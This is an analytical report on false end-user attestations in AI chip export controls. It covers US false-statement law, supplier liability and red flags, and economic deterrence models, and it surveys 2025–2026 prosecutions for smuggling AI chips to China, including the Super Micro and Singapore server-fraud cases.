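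A false statement to a company may be a crime when the government is involved. Anthropic reviews applications for its Specialized Access tier with the US government, so a false claim in an application could fall under section 1001. During the June 2026 export restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a foreigner who claimed to be American to gain access might have committed the export-control offence, if BIS had legal authority for the restriction. Anthropic switched both models off, so the question did not arise.

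### Promises about future use

If a customer says on 5 January that it has no Chinese parent, investigators can check the answer against share agreements and bank transfers from that date. They can't check a promise not to resell access the same way. A customer who resells in April may have meant the promise in January and changed its plans in March after losing its main client.

Prosecutors can treat the promise as a lie only if the customer, when signing, did not intend to keep it. The law treats a person's present intention as a fact. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), an English court held company directors liable for saying they would spend borrowed money on expanding the business when they meant to pay off debts. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of criminal fraud in *Durland v. United States* (1896), which concerned a bond seller who did not intend to honour his promises.

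A broken promise alone doesn't prove that the person who made it intended to break it at the time. The US government accused the mortgage lender Countrywide of fraud for selling poor loans after promising good ones, and a judge imposed a penalty of about $1.27 billion. An appeals court threw out the penalty in *United States ex rel. O'Donnell v. Countrywide Home Loans* (2016) because the government had not proved that Countrywide meant to break its promises when it made them. Without that proof, even a deliberate breach later was not fraud.

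The best evidence that a chip customer lied would date from before the signature. If the customer promised in January not to resell the chips, a December message offering them to a firm in Shenzhen would be strong evidence that the promise was false. A resale the morning after signing would also be suspicious. A resale in April, with no earlier messages, would give prosecutors little evidence of what the customer intended when signing.

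Export law reduces this difficulty by treating a statement as continuing in effect after it is made. Under BIS's regulation, anyone who has made a statement must notify the agency in writing as soon as they receive information from which a reasonably prudent person would know that a material fact or intention has changed or may change. A customer who honestly changed its plans in March could therefore break the rules by not telling BIS.

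It is unclear how far the duty to notify extends down the supply chain. The U.S. Code places it on people who made statements to the Commerce Department about a licence or other authorisation, but BIS's regulation applies it to "every person who has made any representation". A tenant that has written only to a data centre could argue that the regulation goes further than Congress allowed. To convict a tenant, prosecutors would also have to show that it knew its silence was unlawful, and few tenants have heard of the rule.

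Suppliers can avoid part of the problem by asking customers to state present facts instead of making promises. For example, a customer could attest that "we have no agreement, offer or plan to resell access" instead of "we will not resell access." If investigators later find a draft resale contract from the week before the attestation, they can show that the statement was false without having to infer what the customer intended.

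### When an attestation protects the supplier

A supplier deceived by a customer's signed form has some protection, but less than it might expect. BIS's guidance on relying on customers' answers says that it "does not change or interpret" the regulations, so a company can't treat the guidance as formal immunity.

The value of the attestation depends on the rule. The licence requirement in § 744.24, for sales to data centres with restricted customers, applies only if the exporter has knowledge. Morrison Foerster read this as knowledge at the time of the transaction, so evidence found six months later should not make an honest sale unlawful. An exporter that did the required checks and was told a convincing lie would have a good defence.

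Other licence requirements depend on the destination or the buyer's parent company, not on what the exporter knew. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties under the earlier export law without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. A server maker deceived about a buyer's Chinese parent could therefore face a civil penalty, although criminal liability still requires wilfulness. The company's good faith should count in its favour when BIS decides whether to impose a civil penalty and how large to make it.

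An attestation stops protecting a supplier once the supplier learns it is false. BIS's rules forbid anyone to sell, store, finance, use or service an item while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. A server maker that discovers a customer lied can't keep repairing the servers, even if it believed the customer when it sold them. A company that passes on a customer's statement it knows is false also risks making a false statement itself.

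The supplier can report the violation to BIS, which treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty and deliberately hiding a significant violation as a reason to increase it. The report counts as voluntary only if BIS receives it before the government has learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. Senior management must have authorised the report. For a significant violation, the company normally has 180 days to submit a full account. BIS can still refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.

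### When ignoring red flags counts as knowledge

A supplier can legally know something that nobody has told it, because knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that it is true. BIS can infer that awareness if the supplier consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. Suspicion alone isn't enough, but the supplier doesn't have to be certain.

Larkfield's order is a red flag because it doesn't fit a furniture importer's business. BIS's list of red flags also includes a customer with little or no business background. The cloud company therefore has to ask about the order, and a second signature on the same statement would not explain it.

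Suppose the company asks for the retailers' names, a contract and the source of the money. Under BIS's guidance, the company may proceed if the answers make sense. If they don't, it should either decline the order or give BIS the relevant facts, for example in a licence application. If it goes ahead with the red flags unexplained, BIS may treat it as having known about the violation.

BIS's ban on self-blinding can cover a company that neglects to set up reporting procedures, as well as one that tells staff not to seek answers. If a support engineer receives emails from Larkfield's technicians in Shenzhen, the engineer's knowledge can count as the employer's, even if the employer never told engineers to report such emails. BIS's guidance says that the lack of clear procedures could itself be a form of self-blinding.

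Criminal courts apply a stricter test of wilful blindness, which they adopted from a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A compliance officer who carelessly misses Larkfield's age would not meet that test. A sales director who suspects a Chinese owner and tells the staff not to ask for bank records probably would, although prosecutors would also have to prove that the director knew the sale was unlawful.

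Holland & Knight reads the November 2026 rule as presuming knowledge if a data centre doesn't answer. BIS can also sometimes act without proving a violation. In May 2025, it warned that foreign companies might go on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American-controlled goods, for training AI models that could support Chinese weapons or military-intelligence work, even if they had broken no export rule (Mondaq, *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement*, 2025).

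## How penalties deter false statements

The law sets long maximum sentences for many false statements, but a customer decides whether to lie before any prosecutor is involved. When Larkfield Trading's director is asked who owns her company, she knows what the Shenzhen firm is paying her but can only guess at the chance of punishment. Economists' standard model of this decision helps show which customers a heavier penalty could influence and how often somebody has to check the answers.

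### When a lie pays

The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to do better from it than from any other use of his time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different benefits and costs. For a customer filling in a form, a lie pays when

**G > d × r × c × S**

where:

- G is the gain from lying, compared with telling the truth
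- d is the chance that someone detects the lie
- r is the chance that a detected liar is within prosecutors' reach
- c is the chance that a court convicts a liar whom prosecutors can reach
- S is the penalty, expressed in money

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Becker used a single probability of conviction. In *Deterrence*, a chapter on criminal justice reform, the criminologist Daniel Nagin explains that this probability is the product of several, from arrest through to sentence, and that equal changes in them may not deter equally. Separating out r makes little difference for a burglar who lives near his victim, but it can determine whether the penalty deters a foreign customer.

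G is usually smaller than the full value of the chips. If Larkfield's owner could lawfully rent slightly worse chips in China, the gain is only the extra value of the better chips. If an honest answer would probably lead to a licence, the owner has hardly any reason to lie. S can include prison terms as well as fines. Becker converts a prison term into money by adding the earnings a prisoner loses to the value he puts on his freedom, so the same term costs a well-paid executive more than a poorly paid clerk.

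The formula assumes that customers care only about their average loss. A 10% chance of losing $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $100 million both cost $1 million on average, but few people would consider them equally bad. Becker showed that the likelier punishment does more to deter someone who enjoys risk, and the larger one does more to deter someone who dislikes it. He noted that people with experience of the courts commonly thought probability mattered more than severity. If they were right, offenders in his model would have to enjoy risk, at least within the range of punishments they face.

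What counts is the probability that the customer believes in. A well-run investigations unit that nobody has heard of catches liars without deterring any.

### Three customers

Suppose three customers are thinking of hiding a Chinese parent company. The figures in the table are invented. All three customers face the same penalty, so the differences come from the gain and the probabilities.

| | Domestic firm | Foreign shell company | State-backed buyer |
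|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from lying (G) | $2 million | $2 million | $10 million |
| Chance of detection (d) | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| Chance of being within reach (r) | 95% | 5% | 1% |
| Chance of conviction (c) | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Overall chance of punishment | 14.25% | 0.75% | 0.09% |
| Penalty (S) | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Expected penalty | $2.85 million | $150,000 | $18,000 |
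| Expected penalty if S doubles | $5.7 million | $300,000 | $36,000 |
| Penalty needed to make honesty pay | $14 million | $267 million | $11.1 billion |

The domestic firm should tell the truth, because it would gain $2 million by lying and expect to lose $2.85 million. The shell company would gain the same amount and is just as likely to be detected, but its owners live in China, where American prosecutors can rarely reach them. Doubling its penalty adds $150,000 to the expected cost of lying, which still leaves an expected profit of $1.7 million.

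Better detection wouldn't be enough to deter the shell company either. Even if investigators caught every lie and courts convicted everyone prosecutors could reach, the company would expect to lose only $1 million. With d and c as they are in the table, prosecutors would have to be able to reach its owners in two cases out of three to deter it.

The size of the penalty matters more for the domestic firm. If its chance of detection fell from 25% to 10%, its expected penalty would drop to $1.14 million and lying would become profitable. Doubling the penalty to $40 million would then raise the expected penalty to $2.28 million, enough to make lying unprofitable again.

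The table probably overstates what a shell company would lose. A court would collect the same small sum from Larkfield whether it fined the company $20 million or $40 million. A heavier penalty may also lower d, because it gives a liar more reason to pay for a better disguise, such as a second layer of shell companies. It may lower c if jurors want stronger proof before they expose someone to a very long sentence.

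State-backed buyers are the hardest to deter. Their governments could pay the fine or protect the staff involved, and may want the chips for military uses whose value is hard to measure in dollars.

### Rare checks and heavy penalties

Becker's model also contains an argument for relying on attestations. Police and courts are expensive, whereas a legislature can raise a maximum fine for almost nothing. If offenders responded only to the probability of punishment multiplied by the penalty, Becker reasoned, a government could cut the probability nearly to zero, raise the penalty to match, and have the same amount of crime with far fewer police. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the 18th and 19th centuries caught few offenders and punished them severely. The same reasoning would support using a form that nobody checks if a false statement on it carried a possible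 20-year sentence.

The argument depends on how offenders feel about risk. If they enjoy risk, they respond more to the probability of punishment than to its size, and a government that spends less on detection gets more crime. The argument also assumes that the government can impose the larger penalty, which it can't do to a company with no money or an owner who never travels.

### How often to check

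The same formula gives the lowest rate of checking that makes honesty worthwhile. Suppose a supplier audits a share *a* of its customers, chosen at random. An audit exposes a lie with probability *q*, because even a careful auditor can miss a hidden owner. If nobody would otherwise notice the lie, d equals a × q. Honesty then pays at least as well as lying when

a × q × r × c × S ≥ G

Dividing both sides gives the minimum audit rate:

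**a ≥ G ÷ (q × r × c × S)**

If *q* is 80%, the minimum audit rate for the domestic firm is $2 million ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.6 × $20 million), or about 22%, so a supplier that audits roughly one in five such customers comes close to making them all honest. The minimum is 417% for the shell company and more than 10,000% for the state-backed buyer, so even auditing every customer would not deter either from lying.

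Audits can still deter the shell company if failing one costs it money without a trial. Suppose the data centre holds $3 million in prepaid rent and keeps it when an audit exposes a lie. The company loses that money wherever its owners live. The minimum audit rate becomes $2 million ÷ (0.8 × ($0.6 million + $3 million)), or 69%. A provider could audit that often, but it would be expensive with thousands of customers.

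The supplier can save money by choosing which answers to check. The economist Robert Townsend studied this problem, known as costly state verification, in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979). In his setting, a business owner knows how much the business has earned, but an investor has to pay to find out. The cheapest arrangement looks much like a loan. The owner owes a fixed sum, and the investor inspects the books only if the owner says he can't pay it. The owner gains nothing by hiding a good year, because saying he can't pay leads to an inspection. The investor avoids the cost of an inspection whenever the owner pays in full.

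For attestations, this means checking the answers that benefit the customer. No customer has a reason to falsely claim a Chinese parent company, so a supplier can accept that admission without checking it and turn to the licence. A denial is worth checking, but nearly all honest customers give one too, so the supplier has to choose which denials to check, perhaps starting with large orders from new companies. Checking is also less reliable than it is for Townsend's investor, who learns the truth whenever he pays for an inspection. A cloud provider can pay for a thorough search of the Malaysian register and still not find out who is behind Larkfield.

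The minimum audit rate also works only if customers believe that the supplier will keep auditing. Audits that deter lying find very few lies, so the supplier may question whether they are worth the money. If it then cuts back and customers notice, lying becomes worthwhile again. A supplier that earns money from every approved customer has another reason to cut back.

### Certainty and severity

In the formula, a 10% increase in the chance of punishment has the same effect as a 10% increase in the punishment, but research on ordinary crime suggests that people respond more to the chance. *Criminal Deterrence* (Chalfin and McCrary, 2017) reviews the economics literature, mainly from the previous 20 years, and finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing but far less that it responds to the severity of sentences. *Deterrence* (Nagin, 2013), a review written for economists, similarly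 concludes that more police presence consistently deters crime, but that lengthening already long sentences has at most a modest effect.

Deterrence is hard to measure. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers compared crime rates across American states with the probability and length of imprisonment. Nagin explains why such comparisons prove little about deterrence. Prison cuts crime by locking offenders up, even if the threat of it deters no one. States may also change their sentencing because crime has risen.

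He relies instead on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In one, a randomised trial with people who hadn't paid court-ordered fines, the immediate threat of jail, even for a short time, was a powerful incentive to pay. In California, people with two convictions for serious or violent felonies faced at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. The cost of the long sentences probably far exceeded the benefit. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecution brought much longer sentences for gun crimes but had no apparent deterrent effect.

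The other two studies relied on the fact that American courts punish people more harshly once they legally become adults. Lee and McCrary (2009), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, examined felony arrests in Florida and found that the odds of offending fell by only about 2% at 18. Their estimate was precise enough to rule out a fall of 11% or more. They calculated that making sentences 10% longer would reduce offending among young people by at most 1.3%. If the same relationship held for a much larger change, doubling sentences would reduce offending by less than 9%. In the fifth study, young men who reached adulthood thought, on average, that jail for car theft had become 5.2 percentage points more likely, but their own accounts showed no convincing drop in offending.

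Some evidence is more favorable to harsher penalties as a deterrent. When Italy released thousands of prisoners early in 2006, anyone who committed another serious crime within five years had to serve the rest of the old sentence as well. Each additional month left on the old sentence reduced the probability of reoffending by 0.16 percentage points. But a review for the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which covered the Italian release among other cases, found that studies of how much the prospect of prison deters people "mostly said: not much".

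Nagin argues that the chance of being caught matters most, and there is much less evidence about the chance of conviction or prison after an arrest. One reason may be that an arrest can itself lose someone a job or their family's respect, whatever a court later decides. The US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarises his work, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" than the punishment. But Nagin stresses that being caught has to lead to something unpleasant, as it did for the people who owed fines.

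Nagin thinks police deter crime mostly by being seen. In a Minneapolis experiment, doubling patrols in high-crime places cut calls to the police by 6% to 13%. He thinks faster responses and better detective work probably do little to raise the risk of arrest. When German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, robberies rose sharply, but fraud changed less. A patrol can't see a false invoice, and the nearest equivalent to a patrol for a cloud provider may be to ask for bank records before providing any compute, so that the customer faces the check before deciding whether to go ahead with the lie.

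### Companies and borders

Nearly all of this research concerns individuals who break the law in the country where they live. A company might respond more strongly to a heavy fine than a teenager does to a long sentence, because it can get legal advice and work out the cost. But the person who lies for a company often doesn't pay the fine. A sales manager may collect a bonus for the deal and move to another firm before shareholders lose money from the fine.

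In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of corporate crime and found that combinations of measures, such as inspections together with advice and penalties, had more consistent effects than punishment alone. This fits the formula, since a fine deters little without some means of detection.

Corporate fraud often goes undetected. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that in normal times only about a third of the frauds at large American listed companies come to light. The estimate is based on what happened after the audit firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny. Listed companies have published accounts and outside shareholders who may complain. Larkfield has neither, so a lie about its owner may well be harder to detect.

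The crime studies offer almost no evidence about r, since their subjects lived within reach of the courts. Police who identify a street criminal can usually arrest him. American investigators might identify an engineer in Shenzhen who ordered chips but have no way to arrest him. Nagin's conclusion is about the certainty of apprehension, d × r in the formula, so it doesn't support spending heavily on detecting people who can't be arrested, unless detection causes them some other loss.

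Delay also weakens deterrence, because a customer has less reason to avoid a fine due in five years than the same fine due next month. An export-control investigation can take years, and a large model may need only a few months of computing, so the customer may have finished with the chips before a court reaches a verdict. Researchers know less about how the speed of punishment affects deterrence than about the effects of its probability or severity, partly because speed is hard to measure.

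### Whether signing makes people more honest

Becker's formula leaves out the possibility that people dislike lying. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants, who could earn more by misreporting something the experimenters couldn't see, such as the roll of a die. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of the money they could have gained by lying. If most people are somewhat reluctant to lie, a signature might be an easy way to strengthen that reluctance, and it could work as well for customers in Kuala Lumpur as for those in California.

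For several years there seemed to be good evidence that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in. In the first laboratory experiment in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), 101 people solved number puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a mock tax form. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated how many puzzles they had solved, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who didn't sign.

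The paper also reported a field experiment with a car insurer, covering 13,488 policies. Customers had to state their odometer mileage, and a lower figure could mean a cheaper policy. Those who signed at the top of the form appeared to report about 10% more driving. Some government agencies moved the signature line on their own forms as a result.

The finding did not replicate. In *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty* (2020), Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, a team that included all five original authors, ran five experiments based on the same idea with 4,559 participants, then repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235. Signing first made no difference to honesty in any of them. The team also noticed that the insurer's two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment began, which should not happen if the forms were assigned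 at random.

In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada published evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Real drivers' annual mileages cluster around a typical figure, but the mileages in the file were spread evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher. The journal retracted the paper the following month. Dan Ariely, the author who had obtained the data from the insurer, denied fabricating any of it, and the insurer later said that someone had altered the data after it supplied them. In 2023, Data Colada alleged that data from the first laboratory experiment had also been tampered with. Francesca Gino, the author responsible for that experiment, denies falsifying data. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025 after finding that she had committed research misconduct.

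So there is no good evidence for moving the signature line. The failed replications are less informative about whether it helps to have people sign at all, since they mainly compared two places for the signature.

A much larger trial, *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content* (2024), tested the wording of promises. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to play a game in which they earned money and then declared their income for tax. They randomly assigned each person to one of 21 honesty oaths, which experts had proposed and selected, or to no oath. Ten oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no statistically significant effect. Experts predicted the results better than laypeople did, but neither group identified the most effective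 oaths.

This is reasonable evidence that a well-worded promise makes some people more honest, and that a supplier should test its wording before relying on it. But the participants were ordinary people playing for small sums, with no employer telling them what to write. An oath seems less likely to influence someone hired by a Shenzhen company to sign a false form than an honest start-up founder who is tempted to leave out a minor Chinese investor.

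### Whom penalties can still deter

A penalty that can't reach Larkfield's real owner may still influence the people he needs. Suppose he offers the director $30,000 to sign. She lives in Malaysia, which, unlike China, has an extradition treaty with the United States, so assume a 30% chance that US authorities can reach her. If prison would be as bad for her as losing $1 million, and the other probabilities are the same as for the shell company, her expected penalty is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.6 × $1 million, or $45,000, so she should refuse. But the owner can persuade her by offering $50,000, which he can easily afford out of a $2 million gain. The threat of punishment therefore makes fronts more expensive and may make a reliable one harder to find, but a determined buyer can still pay for one.

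Some experimental evidence suggests that intermediaries respond to threats. In Findley, Nielson and Sharman's experiment, fewer American firms offered to set up an anonymous company when the emailed request named the tax authority, which had jurisdiction over them. Employees of American chip and cloud companies are also within American jurisdiction, and their share of the profit from a bad sale is usually small, so under the model they should be easier to deter than the customer. Little research has tested this prediction directly.

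A company caught making false statements can lose more from damage to its reputation than from the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American companies that faced enforcement action for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the damage to reputation, measured by the fall in market value, was more than 7.5 times as large. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) found very little reputational damage in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, probably because pollution mostly hurts people who don't trade with the polluter. Lying to a chip supplier is closer to the accounting cases, because the company deceives a business it will need again. Both papers measure what happened to companies after they were caught, so neither shows how many others stayed honest for fear of the same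 losses.

Penalties plausibly also stop casual liars, such as a software firm that would call itself a security tester if there were no penalty for lying. Such people have only a modest gain at stake and usually live where courts can reach them, so even a small chance of punishment could deter them. The trial with unpaid fines supports this, since ordinary people in it responded to a modest and nearly certain penalty. The behavior studied in tax-audit experiments is even closer to making a false statement on a form. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect on customers for chips or AI models.

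The last argument for penalties is that a signed lie makes prosecution easier, because prosecutors only have to prove one sentence false when they might otherwise have to reconstruct a whole smuggling scheme. If that raised the chance of conviction from 60% to 80%, the expected penalty would rise from $2.85 million to $3.8 million for the domestic firm and from $150,000 to $200,000 for the shell company. Prosecutors have this advantage where a statute clearly covers the statement. Whether it deters anyone is less certain, because the customer has to know about it, and Nagin's evidence that certainty of punishment deters is almost entirely about the risk of arrest rather than conviction.

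## Prosecutions over false end-user statements for AI chips

Between 2025 and November 2026, American prosecutors charged 17 defendants with smuggling AI chips, and Singapore brought a separate case over server purchases. In nearly all of these cases, someone allegedly gave false information about who would use the hardware or where it would go. The cases give some idea of what happens after a customer lies to a chip supplier, including who notices and how long it takes to bring charges.

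Much of the detail is still allegation, taken from indictments and criminal complaints, and prosecutors may fail to prove it in court. Two defendants in the US cases, Alan Hao Hsu and Ting-Wei Sun, have pleaded guilty, as has Hsu's company.

### Two signed certificates

A case in Georgia involves the statements most similar to the attestations that chip sellers now collect. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors allege that Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta planned to buy servers in California and send them through Thailand to China, with Thai companies listed as the buyers.

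In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million. Of these, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for export to China. He signed an "Advanced Computing Certification" stating that the servers were not going to China or any other country under the stricter export rules. In January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

The seller became suspicious that month. It was preparing a compliance review, and English asked the seller to copy Zheng and Kelly on the emails. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied. In February the chipmaker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand, and the sale was never completed.

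In April, English allegedly tried to order 500 servers from the same seller for a second Thai company. He signed an End User Certification naming that company as the end user, but this sale also failed.

If the allegations are true, the certificates did not deter English, who signed two within about six months. The seller and the chipmaker kept checking after he signed, so the certificates did not reassure the seller for long either.

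The certificates are more useful as evidence because prosecutors can compare them with the group's text messages. In June 2023, four months before the first certificate, Kelly wrote that somebody needed more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. English allegedly replied, "I fake these weeks ago." In March 2024, Kelly drafted a message to potential partners that mentioned customers in China and profits of millions of dollars per order. Zheng told him to remove every reference to China because such references would attract the US government's attention. When Kelly said he had already told other people, Zheng answered that "no one can hold it as evidence[] against us."

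Zheng apparently understood that the plan was illegal and thought punishment unlikely. A longer maximum sentence has little effect on someone who doesn't expect to be punished. Agents arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and Kelly and English surrendered three days later.

### The Super Micro case

In the largest case, one of the accused was a senior executive of the seller, the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. AP reports that, according to the indictment, he and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. AP gives the $2.5 billion as the value of the orders, though some reports describe all of it as diverted.

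The defendants and the Southeast Asian company's executives allegedly prepared false documents naming that company as the end user. The company then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes before sending them on, according to Fox News' *Feds charge 3 in $2.5b scheme to smuggle US AI tech*. Super Micro faces no charge, and says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating with the government.

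An end-user statement is meant to help a supplier learn about a customer it doesn't know. On the prosecutors' account, Liaw already knew who the real customers were, and the papers would have helped get the sales past the company's own compliance staff, so better wording on the form would have made no difference.

The third defendant, Sun, was a contractor whom the indictment calls a "fixer". According to the indictment, he helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 for an inspection by a Commerce Department officer, and lied to the officer about machines that had already gone to China. Prosecutors say people in the scheme used a hair dryer to alter labels. An inspection is normally better evidence than a signed statement, but inspectors may count dummies as real servers if they don't switch the machines on.

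The Indian Express reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. His plea does not establish that Liaw or Chang is guilty. When prosecutors announced the charges in March, a court released Liaw on bail, and Chang was a fugitive.

### False destinations

Greg Lui, who owns Earthmade Computer near Los Angeles, allegedly told server manufacturers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore. The FBI says he sold the servers to the Chinese government. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced his arrest on 1 October 2026.

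The indictment describes one order of 27 servers with Nvidia H100 chips, for about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but an alleged co-conspirator soon emailed a Malaysian official that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*. Prosecutors also say that two Malaysian shipping companies paid Earthmade more than $176 million in 2024. Shipping companies are normally paid to move servers, so it is hard to explain why these two would pay Earthmade so much.

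Servers like these needed no licence for export to Malaysia or Singapore at the time, so an exporter who falsely named either country as the destination avoided having to apply for one. Since November 2026, exports to both countries have required a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company. Someone planning the same scheme now would have more reason to lie about the recipient's parent company than about the destination.

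An earlier case in California involved the same route. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested* names Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran the company ALX Solutions. Prosecutors say they founded it shortly after the licence requirement for advanced chips began. It made at least 21 shipments, one of them falsely labelled, to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. According to the fuller text in EIN Presswire's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, the companies that supposedly received the goods never paid for them, and the money came from Hong Kong and China instead.

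Four people in a Florida case allegedly bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never did any real estate business. Prosecutors say they used fake contracts to hide the chips' destination. Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs* reports that they sent about 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China before investigators stopped two further shipments, which contained 50 H200 chips and ten supercomputers with H100s. A real estate company ordering AI chips is similar to BIS's example of a red flag, a bakery that orders lasers.

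Hsu's case in Texas has gone further. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Click2Houston's *Sugar Land man pleads guilty to smuggling AI computer chips to China* (2025) describes Hao Global as a shell company. The main lies were in the shipping papers, which misdescribed the goods and their recipients. Anyone who relied on those papers was probably a carrier or customs official, and the seller may never have seen them.

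Two other men face charges from the same investigation. In the case against Fanyue Gong, straw purchasers (people who buy for someone else while pretending to buy for themselves) allegedly said the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Claiming American use helps a smuggler because a domestic sale isn't an export. Workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, SANDKYAN. CyberScoop reports that an undercover agent watched them do it in a New Jersey warehouse.

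The original lie to a seller allegedly led to several more. The other man, Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Chinese technology company, is accused of agreeing to tell people inspecting the relabelled chips not to mention China, and of discussing what false story might get detained goods released.

### Singapore

Singapore's case depends more directly on what buyers told suppliers. The Singapore Police Force says that Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim conspired to falsely tell Dell that Aperia International would be the end user of Dell's servers. Wei was Aperia's chief executive, Woon its head of sales and Lim its chief financial officer. The alleged conspiracy with Lim ran from November 2023 to February 2025.

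Prosecutors charged Wei and Woon in February and March 2025 and Lim in April 2026. On 6 July 2026 they brought nine more charges against Wei, six for fraud and three for money laundering, for a total of 11. The case now covers statements to Super Micro and Asus as well as Dell. Alkhatib (2026) reports in *Nvidia chips case* that prosecutors also charged Aperia International and two related companies. Another man, Li Ming, has faced a fraud charge since February 2025.

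The transactions are worth $390 million, according to Reuters' *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves $390 million of transactions*. Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million (about US$29 million) of the proceeds on a house, which suggests how much one person can make from a false end-user statement.

Wei and the three companies are contesting all the charges. Their lawyers say the sales involved rules in several countries and have asked the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account. One foreseeable dispute is over who counts as the end user. Aperia had a cloud business, and a company that rents out servers in its own data centre might call itself their end user, but its customers could also call themselves that. If a form requires only the name of "the end user", either answer is arguable, although this argument would not help a company that had sold the servers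 on.

Singapore's prosecutors don't have to show that the servers reached China, because the offence is the false representation. American prosecutors usually have to prove an illegal export or a plan for one. Proving that a company in Singapore passed servers to someone else should be easier than tracing the servers across two more borders.

### Megaspeed

The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing provider, has produced no charges. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 after its monitoring picked up signs of possible diversion. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

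The two departments described these steps in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. The statement doesn't identify the chips or the rules involved, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). Nobody has publicly identified a false end-user statement by the company, so the case can't yet be counted as an attestation case.

Accusations from outside the government are more specific. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a claim from October 2025 that Megaspeed helped move about $2 billion of Nvidia chips into China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws. The article also cites a *New York Times* report that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department gave it permission to supply Megaspeed.

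A supplier's refusal to sell can hurt a foreign customer immediately, without extradition or a trial, but the penalty is much weaker if the customer's subsidiary can keep buying. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings.

### How the lies came to light

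The table compares the cases. The intervals are approximate, and several start from a range of dates because prosecutors allege a series of lies.

| Case | False statement | Who received it | Evidence made public | Time from lie to charge | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Two certificates denying a Chinese destination or naming a Thai end user (alleged) | A Californian server seller | The seller's doubts, a failed end-user check, text messages | 29 months from the first certificate | Charged, March 2026 |
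| Liaw, Chang and Sun | Papers naming a Southeast Asian end user; lies to an inspector (alleged) | Super Micro and the Commerce Department | False documents, dummy servers | Up to two years for the orders; three months for the inspection | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; the other two charged |
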